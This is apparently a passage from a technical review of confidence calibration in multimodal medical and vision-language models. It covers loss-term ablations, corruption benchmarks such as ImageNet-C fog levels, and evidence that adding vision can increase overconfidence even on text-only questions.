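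The pull towards 50% may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. MedGemma got 23% of the MedXpertQA questions right, and at that accuracy the loss is lowest when confidence is about 45%, if the image makes no difference. For Qwen2-VL, which was trained with a weaker pull, the same calculation predicts a gap of only 12 points between confidence and accuracy. Its calibration error was 31 points, so there must be other causes.

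Removing the comparison term from the loss lowered MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 93% to 74%. Removing the term that protects the model's answers lowered accuracy on PMC-VQA by 15 points.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to train a model on pairs of clean and damaged images. The damage in training and testing comes from the same eight types, so the tests do not show whether the method works on unfamiliar damage. The severity of the damage also matters. Fauzan and Surya found that the five standard fog levels in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to a typical visibility of 55 to 110 metres. At all five levels, accuracy stayed within 5 points of accuracy on clear images. A model could therefore pass a test at those levels without showing that its confidence falls when fog is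 thick enough to hide the scene.

### Overconfidence without any image

Weak use of the image cannot explain all overconfidence, because models are also overconfident on questions without images, such as most of those in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* cites Seo and colleagues (2026), who found that replacing the answer barely changed stated confidence in text-only models either. Something unrelated to vision must therefore cause models to state high confidence regardless of the answer.

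The studies do not measure how much of the overconfidence comes from visual input and how much from text. Comparing an image benchmark with a text benchmark would not separate the two, because the questions differ in difficulty and subject. A fairer test would use the same questions with the same information in both forms, such as a chart and a table of its values, and compare confidence and accuracy.

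*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) comes close to this design. The researchers replaced images with written descriptions and put the same questions to LLaVA, an open multimodal model. Accuracy fell and the model became severely overconfident. Details missing from the descriptions could explain some of the change. But calibration partly recovered when the researchers generated new images from the descriptions, even though these images could not restore the missing details. Confidence must therefore depend on the form of the input as well as the information it contains.

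On text-only questions, multimodal models were often less accurate and worse calibrated than their base language models. Adding vision may therefore make a model more overconfident even when a question has no image.
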